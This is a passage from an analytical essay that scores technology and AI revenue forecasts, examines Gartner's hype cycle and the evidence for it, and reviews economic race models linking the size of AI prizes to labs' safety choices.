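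The sales incentives that Hildebrand described have the opposite effect. They influence which forecasts get published, so published forecasts can be too high even when every analyst is honest. Suppose that a market will be worth $10 billion and five firms make unbiased guesses of $4 billion, $7 billion, $10 billion, $13 billion and $16 billion. If journalists and founders quote only the highest, the best-known forecast will be 1.6 times the market's actual size, even though the average guess was right.

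Forecasters' ratings of their own accuracy aren't much help in judging their forecasts. By 1987, companies that sold models for predicting the sales of packaged goods had compared forecasts with results more than 1,500 times. The record looked impressive, but Armstrong and colleagues questioned it because the companies were rating a service they sold.

### Connected devices, headsets, robotaxis and early AI

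The table below lists well-known forecasts from four fields that attracted a lot of publicity in the 2010s. Each had a number, a date and a later figure to compare it with. Because this is not a random sample, the proportion that were too high can't be applied to forecasts in general, but the sizes of the errors are still informative.

Cisco, a network equipment maker, and Gartner, a research firm, both forecast the number of devices on the internet in 2020. Gartner left out computers, tablets and phones. The outcome figures for both forecasts come from another research firm, IoT Analytics, so part of the error may come from the firms counting devices differently. For headsets and AI, IDC published both the forecasts and the later estimates. General Motors made the forecast for Cruise, its robotaxi company.

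| Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2011: 50 billion connected devices in 2020 | 21.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Gartner, 2013: 26 billion connected devices in 2020, without computers, tablets and phones | 11.7 billion | 2.2 |
| IDC, 2016: $162 billion of spending on virtual and augmented reality in 2020 | $12.0 billion | 13.5 |
| General Motors, 2022: $1 billion of revenue for Cruise in 2025 | none | infinite |
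| IDC, 2016: $47 billion of spending on AI in 2020 | $50.1 billion | 0.94 |
| IDC, 2018: $77.6 billion of spending on AI in 2022 | $118 billion | 0.66 |

IDC made its headset forecast and its first AI forecast in the same year and for the same target year. The headset forecast was off by a factor of 13.5, while the AI forecast was almost exactly right. A general bias towards optimism can't explain the difference. Businesses found uses for AI, but most people who tried a headset didn't want to wear one for long. The AI forecast does look slightly more accurate than it was, because IDC renamed and redefined its AI spending categories over the years, and a broader category makes an old forecast look lower by comparison.

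Cruise's forecast failed within three years. The company stopped carrying paying passengers in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by then, so a forecast for the self-driving industry could still come true even though Cruise's had failed.

The table omits the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people would work, shop and play, because its ratio of forecast to actual sales depends almost entirely on how the market is defined. In 2021, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, forecast a metaverse market of about $800 billion in 2024. More than half was to come from video games and gaming hardware, and the rest from social media advertising and live entertainment. Meta, which renamed itself after the idea, had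 2024 revenue of about $2.1 billion from the division that makes its headsets, which gives a ratio of about 380. But the research firm Newzoo put worldwide sales of video games in 2024 at a little over $180 billion. Compared with that figure, the games and hardware part of the forecast has a ratio of about 2.2, or less if hardware sales are added to the total.

Some AI forecasts from before the current boom were too high. In 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped its Watson AI system would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. Watson never earned that much, and IBM sold much of Watson's health business in 2022. IDC's forecasts came closer partly because they covered every seller, so one company's failure mattered less.

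### Generative AI and the labs' own forecasts

Some market forecasts made after ChatGPT's release have already proved too low. In 2023, the research firm MarketsandMarkets forecast that the generative AI market would grow from $11.3 billion that year to $51.8 billion in 2028. This implies constant growth of 35.6% a year, which would put the market at about $28 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). With about $16.9 billion more in the third quarter, its revenue for the first nine months was about $33.2 billion, more than the forecast implied for the whole market that year.

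Bloomberg Intelligence was less cautious that year, forecasting a market of $1.3 trillion in 2032. But that total includes chips and advertising, and 2032 is still six years away.

OpenAI and Anthropic underestimated their own sales as well. In September 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. Its actual revenue that year was about $13.1 billion. Early in 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $12 billion in 2027 and hoped for $34.5 billion if everything went well. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was almost $34.5 billion.

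Most of the labs' later forecasts are for annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for $20 billion at the end of 2026, or $26 billion at best. It passed both figures early in the second quarter, when its annualized revenue reached $30 billion, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Anthropic then told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and an annualized figure above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the results as more than $11.5 billion and $65 billion.

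OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectation, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed at least part of the shortfall to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model.

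| Lab's forecast | Result | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024: revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | about $13.1 billion | 0.89 |
| Anthropic, October 2025: annualized revenue of up to $26 billion at the end of 2026 | $65 billion by the end of July | 0.40 so far |
| Anthropic, mid-2026: revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter | more than $11.5 billion | at most 0.95 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026: annualized revenue above $50 billion at the end of July | $65 billion | 0.77 |
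| OpenAI, 2026: annualized revenue of about $62.5 billion at the end of November | about $50 billion | 1.25 |

Anthropic's mid-2026 forecasts weren't very demanding. InterCapital put its annualized revenue at $47 billion in late May, so reaching $50 billion by the end of July required little further growth. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Companies in that position have good reason to set targets they can beat, though most of the companies that Alhusaini and colleagues studied still missed their profit targets.

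OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two labs that succeeded. Forecasts by AI start-ups that ran out of money are much harder to find, and including them would raise the average ratio of forecast to actual revenue. The two labs' results still show that insiders with full access to the accounts can underestimate AI revenue by more than half over a single year, and that a forecast from the same industry can be 25% too high a few months later. An outside firm that forecasts the 2034 market to three or four significant digits is claiming far more precision than the labs have achieved in forecasting their own revenue.

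### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Scoring a forecast requires an agreed outcome, but for several weeks in 2026 there were two conflicting figures for OpenAI's revenue. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, a difference that was not due to lost customers.

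The main explanation is that the labs account differently for sales through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an Anthropic model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, drawing on accounting professor Francine McKenna). For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. If the cut is $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and OpenAI records $80, but both have $80 left for other expenses.

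Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, or only an agent. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), while OpenAI considers the smaller figure more accurate. Sources told Mills that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

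Partners' cuts may not account for the full $20 billion. To do so, they would have to equal $20 of every $70 that customers spent on OpenAI's products, including what they bought directly from OpenAI. This is possible only if partners sell a great deal and keep much of the money.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects several other accounts, including one from The Information that traced the reports to one investor's estimate. The investor made it after OpenAI's chief financial officer said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. An earlier report had put annualized revenue at $40 billion in mid-August, including money from Microsoft's sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. The investor may have increased that $40 billion by 70%, which gives $68 billion. This is only a guess, but if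 it is right, the estimate counted the growth from June to August twice.

People also disagree about OpenAI's part in this. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a source told CNN that the $70 billion hadn't come from the company, while a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the September figure was lower than OpenAI had earlier signalled to investors.

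People could disagree about annualized revenue even if the labs accounted for partner sales in the same way, because companies can calculate it from a quarter, a month or even a single day, as Forlini points out. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $46 billion, while its annualized revenue at the end of July was $65 billion. The gap is mostly real growth. But third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, barely more than the July figure, so either growth slowed sharply in August and September or the July figure was too high.

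OpenAI's annualized revenue figure is itself partly a forecast. The company adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. A forecast of OpenAI's annualized revenue can therefore be scored against the company's own figure without checking what customers finally paid.

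Which company has the higher revenue can depend on the accounting method. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was perhaps most likely that his company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026 it had, on the figures that the two companies used. But if OpenAI's sales were nearing $70 billion a year by Anthropic's method at the end of September, the two were about level, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

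In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina's account of a Bloomberg report. Revenue calculated by OpenAI's own method would have to grow 40% in December alone to reach that figure. If the September estimate was right, OpenAI had almost reached $70 billion by Anthropic's method before it made the forecast.

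## Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Many people who distrust revenue forecasts still expect excitement about a new technology to build, collapse and later give way to steady use. Gartner calls this pattern the hype cycle and has charted it since 1995. If the model is right, an investor could tell from a technology's place on the curve whether expectations are inflated, without waiting for the revenue.

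### The curve and how Gartner draws it

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained the model to the firm's clients. The curve has five phases:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, usually before there is a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the press is enthusiastic and suppliers multiply, but hardly anyone has adopted the technology and the products work poorly.
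3. Trough of disillusionment: early trials fail, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close.
4. Slope of enlightenment: better products appear and buyers learn what the technology is good for. Adoption often starts well below 5% of the potential market.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30% of the target audience.

Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility", while Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes it as a measure of expectations. Neither label fits the whole curve. Linden and Fenn attributed the first rise mainly to media speculation and the second to better products and growing adoption, so the curve reflects media attention at first and use later. They also wrote that hype usually disappears once a technology is fully mature, which is hard to reconcile with a visibility curve that ends on a plateau.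 The curve's height also can't be compared between technologies, because each has its own scale.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. They judge the early phases mostly by the amount of hype, and the later ones by performance and adoption. A technology can have several positions at once, depending on its use. In 2003, speech recognition was on the "slope of enlightenment" for call centres but in the "trough of disillusionment" for desktop computers. Gartner makes more than 130 hype cycle charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*.

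The charts also give each technology's estimated time to the plateau, usually as a range such as two to five years or more than ten. Linden and Fenn thought that a normal technology took five to eight years to go through the cycle, a fast one two to four, and a slow one a decade or two. They counted AI among the slow ones and called it a "phoenix", a technology that keeps alternating between enthusiasm and disappointment.

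### Howard Fosdick's earlier graph

Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who introduced the hype cycle in 1995, described it as an observation she and her colleagues had made about technology (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, instead traces both the graph and the name to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick in Enterprise Systems Journal, which had a "hype phase" and showed publicity peaking well before a technology became useful to a company's IT department. Linden and Fenn credited Fosdick "and others" with noticing that hype comes before maturity, but didn't say that Fenn had adapted his graph. Fosdick seems to have been delighted that the idea caught on.

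Gartner's version is a single curve that always includes a recovery. Fosdick drew usefulness as a separate line and didn't assume that a hyped technology would become useful. He wanted to help IT managers identify the ones that would.

### What a test would need

Examples can't settle whether the hype cycle model is true. The internet had a boom, a crash and a recovery, but people remember it partly because it recovered. A fair test would require selecting technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out and keeping the failures in the sample.

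A fair test of the hype cycle would fix a measure of expectations in advance, such as the number of news articles. Otherwise an analyst who already believes in the curve can find a peak and a trough in almost any history. Linden and Fenn's list of special cases makes this easier. Fast technologies may skip the peak and the trough, "ghosts" may stay in the trough for years, and others may go extinct, split up or vanish into other products. All of these happen, but a model that allows for all of them rules out very few outcomes.

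Even a real fall in attention might not reflect disillusionment. Gartner picks technologies for its best-known chart partly because they have particularly high levels of hype, as Fenn told Bicheno (2010) in *The hype cycle*. Suppose press coverage of 100 technologies rises and falls at random. If an analyst picks the ten with the most coverage this year, most of them will probably get less next year, even though nobody has become disappointed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a test of the hype cycle has to show a bigger or more regular fall than this effect would produce.

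Finally, the model's timing has to be right. A technology that recovers after 30 years is no help to a company that budgeted for five. Checking the timing requires an agreed definition of when a technology has reached the plateau. According to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005), Gartner's 2005 chart assessed 44 technologies, including podcasting, over the coming decade. Edison Research's survey found that in 2015 a third of Americans had listened to a podcast at some time, but only 17% had done so in the past month. If the threshold for the plateau is 30%, podcasting had reached it by the first measure but was just over halfway there by the second.

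### What the tests found

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed the 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles, to measure visibility, and with internet searches, to measure users' interest. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and proposed that the firm base its placements on an explicit mathematical model. News counts and searches are the right kind of measure, but three technologies in one industry are a small sample, and seven years is too short for a slow technology to go through the whole cycle.

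Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared the hypes around internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles*. All three technologies went through a hype, but its shape differed. They attribute the differences partly to people holding expectations at several levels. For example, a failed trial may discredit one treatment while doctors and funders still believe in gene therapy as a whole, and that wider belief can sustain the field. A comparison of three chosen cases can show that the pattern varies, but not how often technologies follow it.

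In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the research and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records, where they should be easiest to find, but found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, but not necessarily Gartner's model.

The broadest count came from *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, that Machine Learning Times republished. Mullany reviewed the more than 200 technologies on Gartner's emerging technologies charts from 2000 to 2016. Over 50 appeared in only one year. Of those that Gartner tracked for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before reaching the mainstream. Only a handful recognizably followed the curve, and Gartner missed the early stages of most of the important technologies of the period.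 Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't obey the hype cycle, and his firm wrote that Gartner's predictions had done "not that well".

The Economist updated this work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, they also imply how many fall into the trough at all:

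share entering the trough × 0.4 = 0.2, so the share is 0.5.

About half of the technologies would therefore have had no trough. Some became widely used without one, and others presumably faded before they were well known enough to cause widespread disappointment.

These numbers are rough. Mullany and The Economist relied on Gartner's placements, so their counts depend on its analysts' judgments about what counts as a trough. A technology that disappears from one chart hasn't necessarily failed, since Gartner may have renamed it or moved it to one of its other 130 charts. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. Still, the counts would have to be missing a great many recoveries for the full cycle to be the normal case.

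A technology's position on the hype cycle can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. On the 2010 chart, 4G mobile networks and 3D televisions were both close to the peak, with tablets such as the iPad just behind, according to CIO's *3d tvs top hype cycle* (2010). 4G became standard on phones, and tablets sold in the hundreds of millions, but the last big manufacturers stopped making 3D televisions in 2017.

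### Generative AI and AGI on the charts

Generative AI went straight to the peak of Gartner's hype cycle in 2023, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*. Gartner expected it to deliver its full benefit in two to five years. In June 2024, Gartner wrote that the technology had passed the peak and in most cases had yet to deliver the expected business value, according to 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*. By 2025 it was in the trough, and its full benefit was again expected to be two to five years away, according to *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* (2025).

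The table shows these placements alongside OpenAI's annualized revenue. The Information reported the 2023 and 2024 figures, and OpenAI reported the 2025 figure.

| Chart | Gartner's placement | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Generative AI at the peak | about $1 billion in August |
| 2024 | Past the peak | about $3.4 billion in June |
| 2025 | In the trough | about $10 billion in June |
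| 2026 | Generative AI applications on the slope | about $50 billion in November |

OpenAI's revenue grew about tenfold while generative AI was sliding from the peak into the trough. Revenue growth alone doesn't refute that placement, because the axis is supposed to show expectations, not sales. But investors' expectations were rising too. Their valuation of OpenAI went from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. Linden and Fenn, by contrast, describe the trough as a time when suppliers' shares are fairly cheap and many suppliers fail.

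Corporate buyers had more reason to be disappointed. Many of their projects were stalling in 2025, and only 43% of organizations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, according to BigDATAwire (2025). A year later, Gartner found that just 3% of organizations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI, and only 22% had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their plans (Moore, 2026). These surveys are consistent with a trough among corporate buyers, though Gartner also produces the hype cycle chart. The results could also mean that the products were useful but the goals were too high.

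Generative AI may have been in a trough for IT managers while it was near a peak for investors. Gartner's chart uses one line for both groups, so it could easily mislead someone who wants to know whether investment is about to fall sharply.

The 2026 charts are harder to compare with the earlier ones because Gartner divided generative AI into 30 technologies. None had reached the plateau by late May, according to Digital Today's Chi-gyu Hwang, though applications such as coding assistants were on the slope. Hwang also reports that more than half of the target markets had adopted the technology, well above the 30% that Linden and Fenn use to mark the start of the plateau. Gartner's current definition also includes more users seeing real benefits, and by that standard the surveys give some reason to wait before placing the technology on the plateau. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for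 GenAI* (2026) predicted that assistants and applications would reach the plateau "soon".

The 2023 estimate that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years can still come true. It covers 2025 to 2028, and the same estimate made in 2025 covers 2027 to 2030. If generative AI reaches the plateau in 2027 or 2028, both estimates will have been right, but ranges this wide would have been right about many other technologies too.

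Some of Gartner's forecasts are easier to check. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expected companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Researchers with access to a representative sample of companies could count those cancellations.

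In 2017, Gartner predicted that AGI would take more than ten years to reach the plateau, and Gartner (2025) again listed it among the year's emerging technologies. Analysts place young technologies on the cycle mostly by their hype, so AGI's position mostly reflects how much people talk about it. Gartner's forecasts of when AGI will reach the plateau are also hard to prove wrong, because there is no agreed product that 30% of a target audience could adopt.

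### A guide for buyers

Gartner defends the charts by saying they are meant to help companies decide when to buy. It suggests that executives who like risk may gain from moving early, more moderate ones should insist on a cost-benefit analysis, and cautious ones should wait until others have shown results. Linden and Fenn's main lesson was that a company shouldn't adopt a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has gone out of fashion. They called the hype cycle a useful educational tool and recommended other methods, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies.

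Gartner also accepts that some technologies fail. Gerard treats the label "obsolete before plateau" in a 2018 guide as a late admission of this, but Linden and Fenn had already described technologies that go extinct before reaching the plateau. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* also said that some technologies never come out of the trough. Gartner is less careful on its page about the 2025 emerging technologies chart, which says that a technology "inevitably" disappoints and eventually finds its true application, without mentioning that some never do.

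The defence is sound for the advice, since ignoring fashion and asking other customers for results is sensible whether or not the curve exists. But companies can follow that advice without 130 charts a year. The charts add each technology's position on the curve and an estimate of the years until it reaches the plateau. Even if Gartner calls this a guide, a buyer who delays a project because of it is relying on a forecast.

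### Evidence for both sides of a boom

The curve rises, falls and then rises again, so someone in the middle of a boom can see that interest is growing but can't tell whether this is the first rise, which precedes a crash, or the second, which precedes lasting success. Linden and Fenn also allow for a smaller second peak at the start of the second rise, which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

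Both optimists and pessimists can use the hype cycle to support their views. An optimist can treat a slump as a stage on the way to success. Gerard found this reasoning throughout the promotion of Bitcoin and blockchains, and objected that during the trough nobody yet has evidence that the technology will recover. The Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'* used a milder version, placing generative AI in the trough and describing the slope and the plateau as stages it would reach later. A pessimist can treat fast growth as a sign of the peak, and take each good quarter as further evidence of a coming crash.

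OpenAI's revenue hardly grew between September and November 2026. This could be the trough of the hype cycle, before a recovery, or the end of the peak, before a decline. Data on whether customers renew their contracts and save more than they pay would be much better evidence.

The Economist's estimates don't justify confidence in either a recovery or a crash. A slump is a slightly bad sign for a technology if six in ten never leave the trough, and growth isn't much of a reason to expect a crash if half never enter it. The estimates also average over very different technologies, and few of those on Gartner's charts had a supplier with billions of dollars in sales when they entered the trough. An investor who knows a company's revenue, costs and debts should give the averages little weight.

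### Analysts as makers of expectations

A chart that predicts badly could still influence what people buy. Pollock and Williams call firms such as Gartner promissory organizations because they sell expectations about the future. In their account, analysts report what an industry believes and also help decide which promises buyers take seriously. Some of their statements have much more influence than others. A doubtful word about a supplier can lose it a contract, as happened in the English council's purchase, while a prediction about the distant future may be forgotten without harm to anyone.

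Analysts are well placed to have this influence because they talk to both sides of the market. Gartner reports that its advice draws on more than 510,000 client interactions and 23,000 supplier briefings. Suppliers employ specialists in analyst relations to make a good impression at these briefings. Gartner says that its research is free of outside influence, but even honest analysts judge hype partly from what clients and suppliers tell them, and those people have read last year's chart. If a client is excited about AI agents because Gartner put them near the peak, the client's excitement becomes evidence for keeping them there.

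It is unclear how much the hype cycle influences companies. Steinert and Leifer describe it as a strong influence on large companies' technology strategy and investment, but they tested only its accuracy. Researchers could measure its influence by comparing how much companies spent on similar technologies after Gartner placed them at different points on the cycle.

Generative AI is only one case, but it is evidence against Gartner's placements having a very strong effect on spending. Gartner put it in the trough in 2025, and OpenAI's revenue was about five times as high by the end of the following year. Spending might have grown even faster without that placement. Some buyers may also have taken the placement as encouragement, since Linden and Fenn recommend the trough as a time to start looking at a technology seriously.

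## What economic models predict about bigger prizes and safety

If market projections do change what founders and investors believe, economic models can help work out the consequences. Models can show which assumptions an argument depends on, though not how AI labs really behave. The argument that bigger prizes make labs less careful depends on assumptions about what a lab would lose in an accident and how many rivals the prize attracts.

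### The big market delusion

A lab's prize is the money it expects to make, which depends on its share of the market as well as the market's size. Founders and investors can therefore overestimate the prize even when the market forecast is right. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argued that big markets attract overconfident founders and equally overconfident investors. Investors price each firm as if it will win a large share, so together they pay too much for the firms.

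Suppose five firms compete in a market forecast to be worth $100 billion a year, and investors price each firm as if it will win a 40% share. Together, the five prices imply $200 billion in annual revenue. Even if the forecast is right and nobody else sells anything, the firms will earn only half of that. This can happen without any investor making an obvious mistake, because a 40% share is plausible for any one firm, and someone who studies one firm at a time never adds up the shares.

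In August 2015, Damodaran used the market value of each listed online advertising company to estimate the revenue it would need in 2025 for investors to break even (Damodaran, 2019, *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*). The total was $523 billion, even without counting private companies such as Snapchat. That was 112% of the $466 billion he expected the whole online advertising market to reach on optimistic assumptions.

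The market then outgrew his estimate. Meta, Google and Amazon alone sold about $480 billion of advertising in 2024. Facebook had needed revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, and its parent company, Meta, took in more than $160 billion in 2024. Implied market shares above 100% show that either the stock prices or the market forecast must be wrong, but they don't show which one.

Cannabis fits the theory better. In October 2018, the ten largest listed cannabis companies were together worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. About a year later, cannabis shares had lost more than half their value. But Cornell and Damodaran chose their cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often a big market leads investors to overpay.

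Damodaran's slides on AI, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), repeat the exercise. He puts the combined value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he considers conservative. To justify that value at a 20% operating margin, they would need about $5 trillion in annual revenue in ten years. That is 125% to 167% of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion market he proposed as an alternative to the largest TAMs, but only 17% of Anthropic's reported $30 trillion TAM. An inflated TAM can therefore hide the delusion, because almost any set of share prices seems reasonable if the assumed market is large enough.

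### Patent races

Economists were modelling races for a prize long before anyone applied the idea to AI labs. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, several firms pursue the same invention, and only the first to succeed gets the reward. A firm that spends more has a better chance of succeeding in any given year, but nobody knows when the invention will come. Loury's firms commit their research money at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same title, had them pay a fixed cost to enter and then keep paying for research until somebody wins. Each firm's expected profit is then

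profit = (V × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F

where V is the prize, x is the firm's research spending per year, h is its yearly rate of success, a is its rivals' combined rate, r is the interest rate and F is the fixed cost.

A larger prize V makes each increase in h more valuable, so in both models a firm spends more on research if its rivals stay the same. A larger V also raises profit, which attracts more firms until another entrant couldn't cover its costs. Both effects make the invention arrive sooner. For example, if each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, two firms take five years on average to produce the invention and five firms take two years.

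The two models make opposite predictions about how a firm responds to more rivals. In Loury's model, each firm spends less, because its chance of winning falls while its initial bill stays the same. Each firm spends more in Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay only until someone wins. More rivals tend to end the race sooner, so a given rate of spending costs less in total, and a slow firm is more likely to miss the prize. Whether new entrants make existing labs hurry may therefore depend on when labs pay for their computers.

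Loury also concluded that, for a given number of firms, each spends more on research than is best for society, because part of its gain from going faster is a prize that a rival would otherwise have won. But neither model includes accidents, so the worst result of going too fast in either is wasted money.

A bigger prize may not attract many new labs. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models an AGI race in which every team pays for research and only one wins. In the model, only the most competitive teams take part. Naudé and Dimitri expected the difficulty of AGI to keep the number of teams small. If so, inflated projections might mostly bring more money to existing labs.

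### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a choice of safety level to the race model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

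A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team also becomes more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, so

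s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are less careful when there are more of them and when they hate losing more. They are more careful when μ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of a disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. The columns differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

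| Teams and enmity | They know nothing | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

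The model has no separate number for the size of the prize, but a bigger prize can act through enmity. Suppose that winning is worth W, losing is worth nothing and a disaster costs each team D. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, enmity is then

e = W / (W + D).

Raising the prize W from 1 to 9 while D stays at 1 raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. This increases the probability of a disaster from 20% to 56% for five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 2. But if D also grows ninefold, enmity stays at 0.5 and the bigger prize has no effect.

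### Rivals who copy, wait or catch up

Real labs don't calculate an equilibrium once and stick to it. Han and colleagues have studied idealised AI races with evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), their work and similar analyses show that incentives, regulation and differences between players can all change how common unsafe behaviour is.

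*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. In each round, a company either moves one step safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps unsafely, which raises its risk of a setback. The company ahead at the end gets the prize, and companies tied for the lead share it. A setback wipes out everything the company has earned, including its income from earlier rounds.

The rules make it possible to work out when a bigger prize leads to recklessness. Suppose that a company earns A over the rounds, the prize is B, and a company that always cuts corners has a setback with probability q. If both companies are careful, each gets A + B/2. If only one cuts corners, it can expect (1 − q)(A + B), ignoring small differences in income between safe and unsafe rounds. For q below 50%, cutting corners pays when

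B > qA / (0.5 − q).

Against a careful rival, cutting corners at a 25% risk of a setback is profitable only if the prize exceeds the company's other income. At a 40% risk, the prize has to be four times that income, and at 50% or more, no prize is large enough. When cutting corners is profitable, players in an evolutionary model would start to copy it, even though two reckless companies still tie and end up worse off than two careful ones.

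*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A moderately hostile state that is behind waits unless it catches up, and a state too weak to gain much by gambling also waits. A very hostile state close behind the leader is willing to deploy early. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble, so an even race can be safer than one with a narrow lead.

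Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer can lead states to use more dangerous versions of it. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers may respond to better brakes by driving faster. The extra risk can cancel some or all of the benefit, so better safety research doesn't necessarily make a race safer.

### Models that vary the prize

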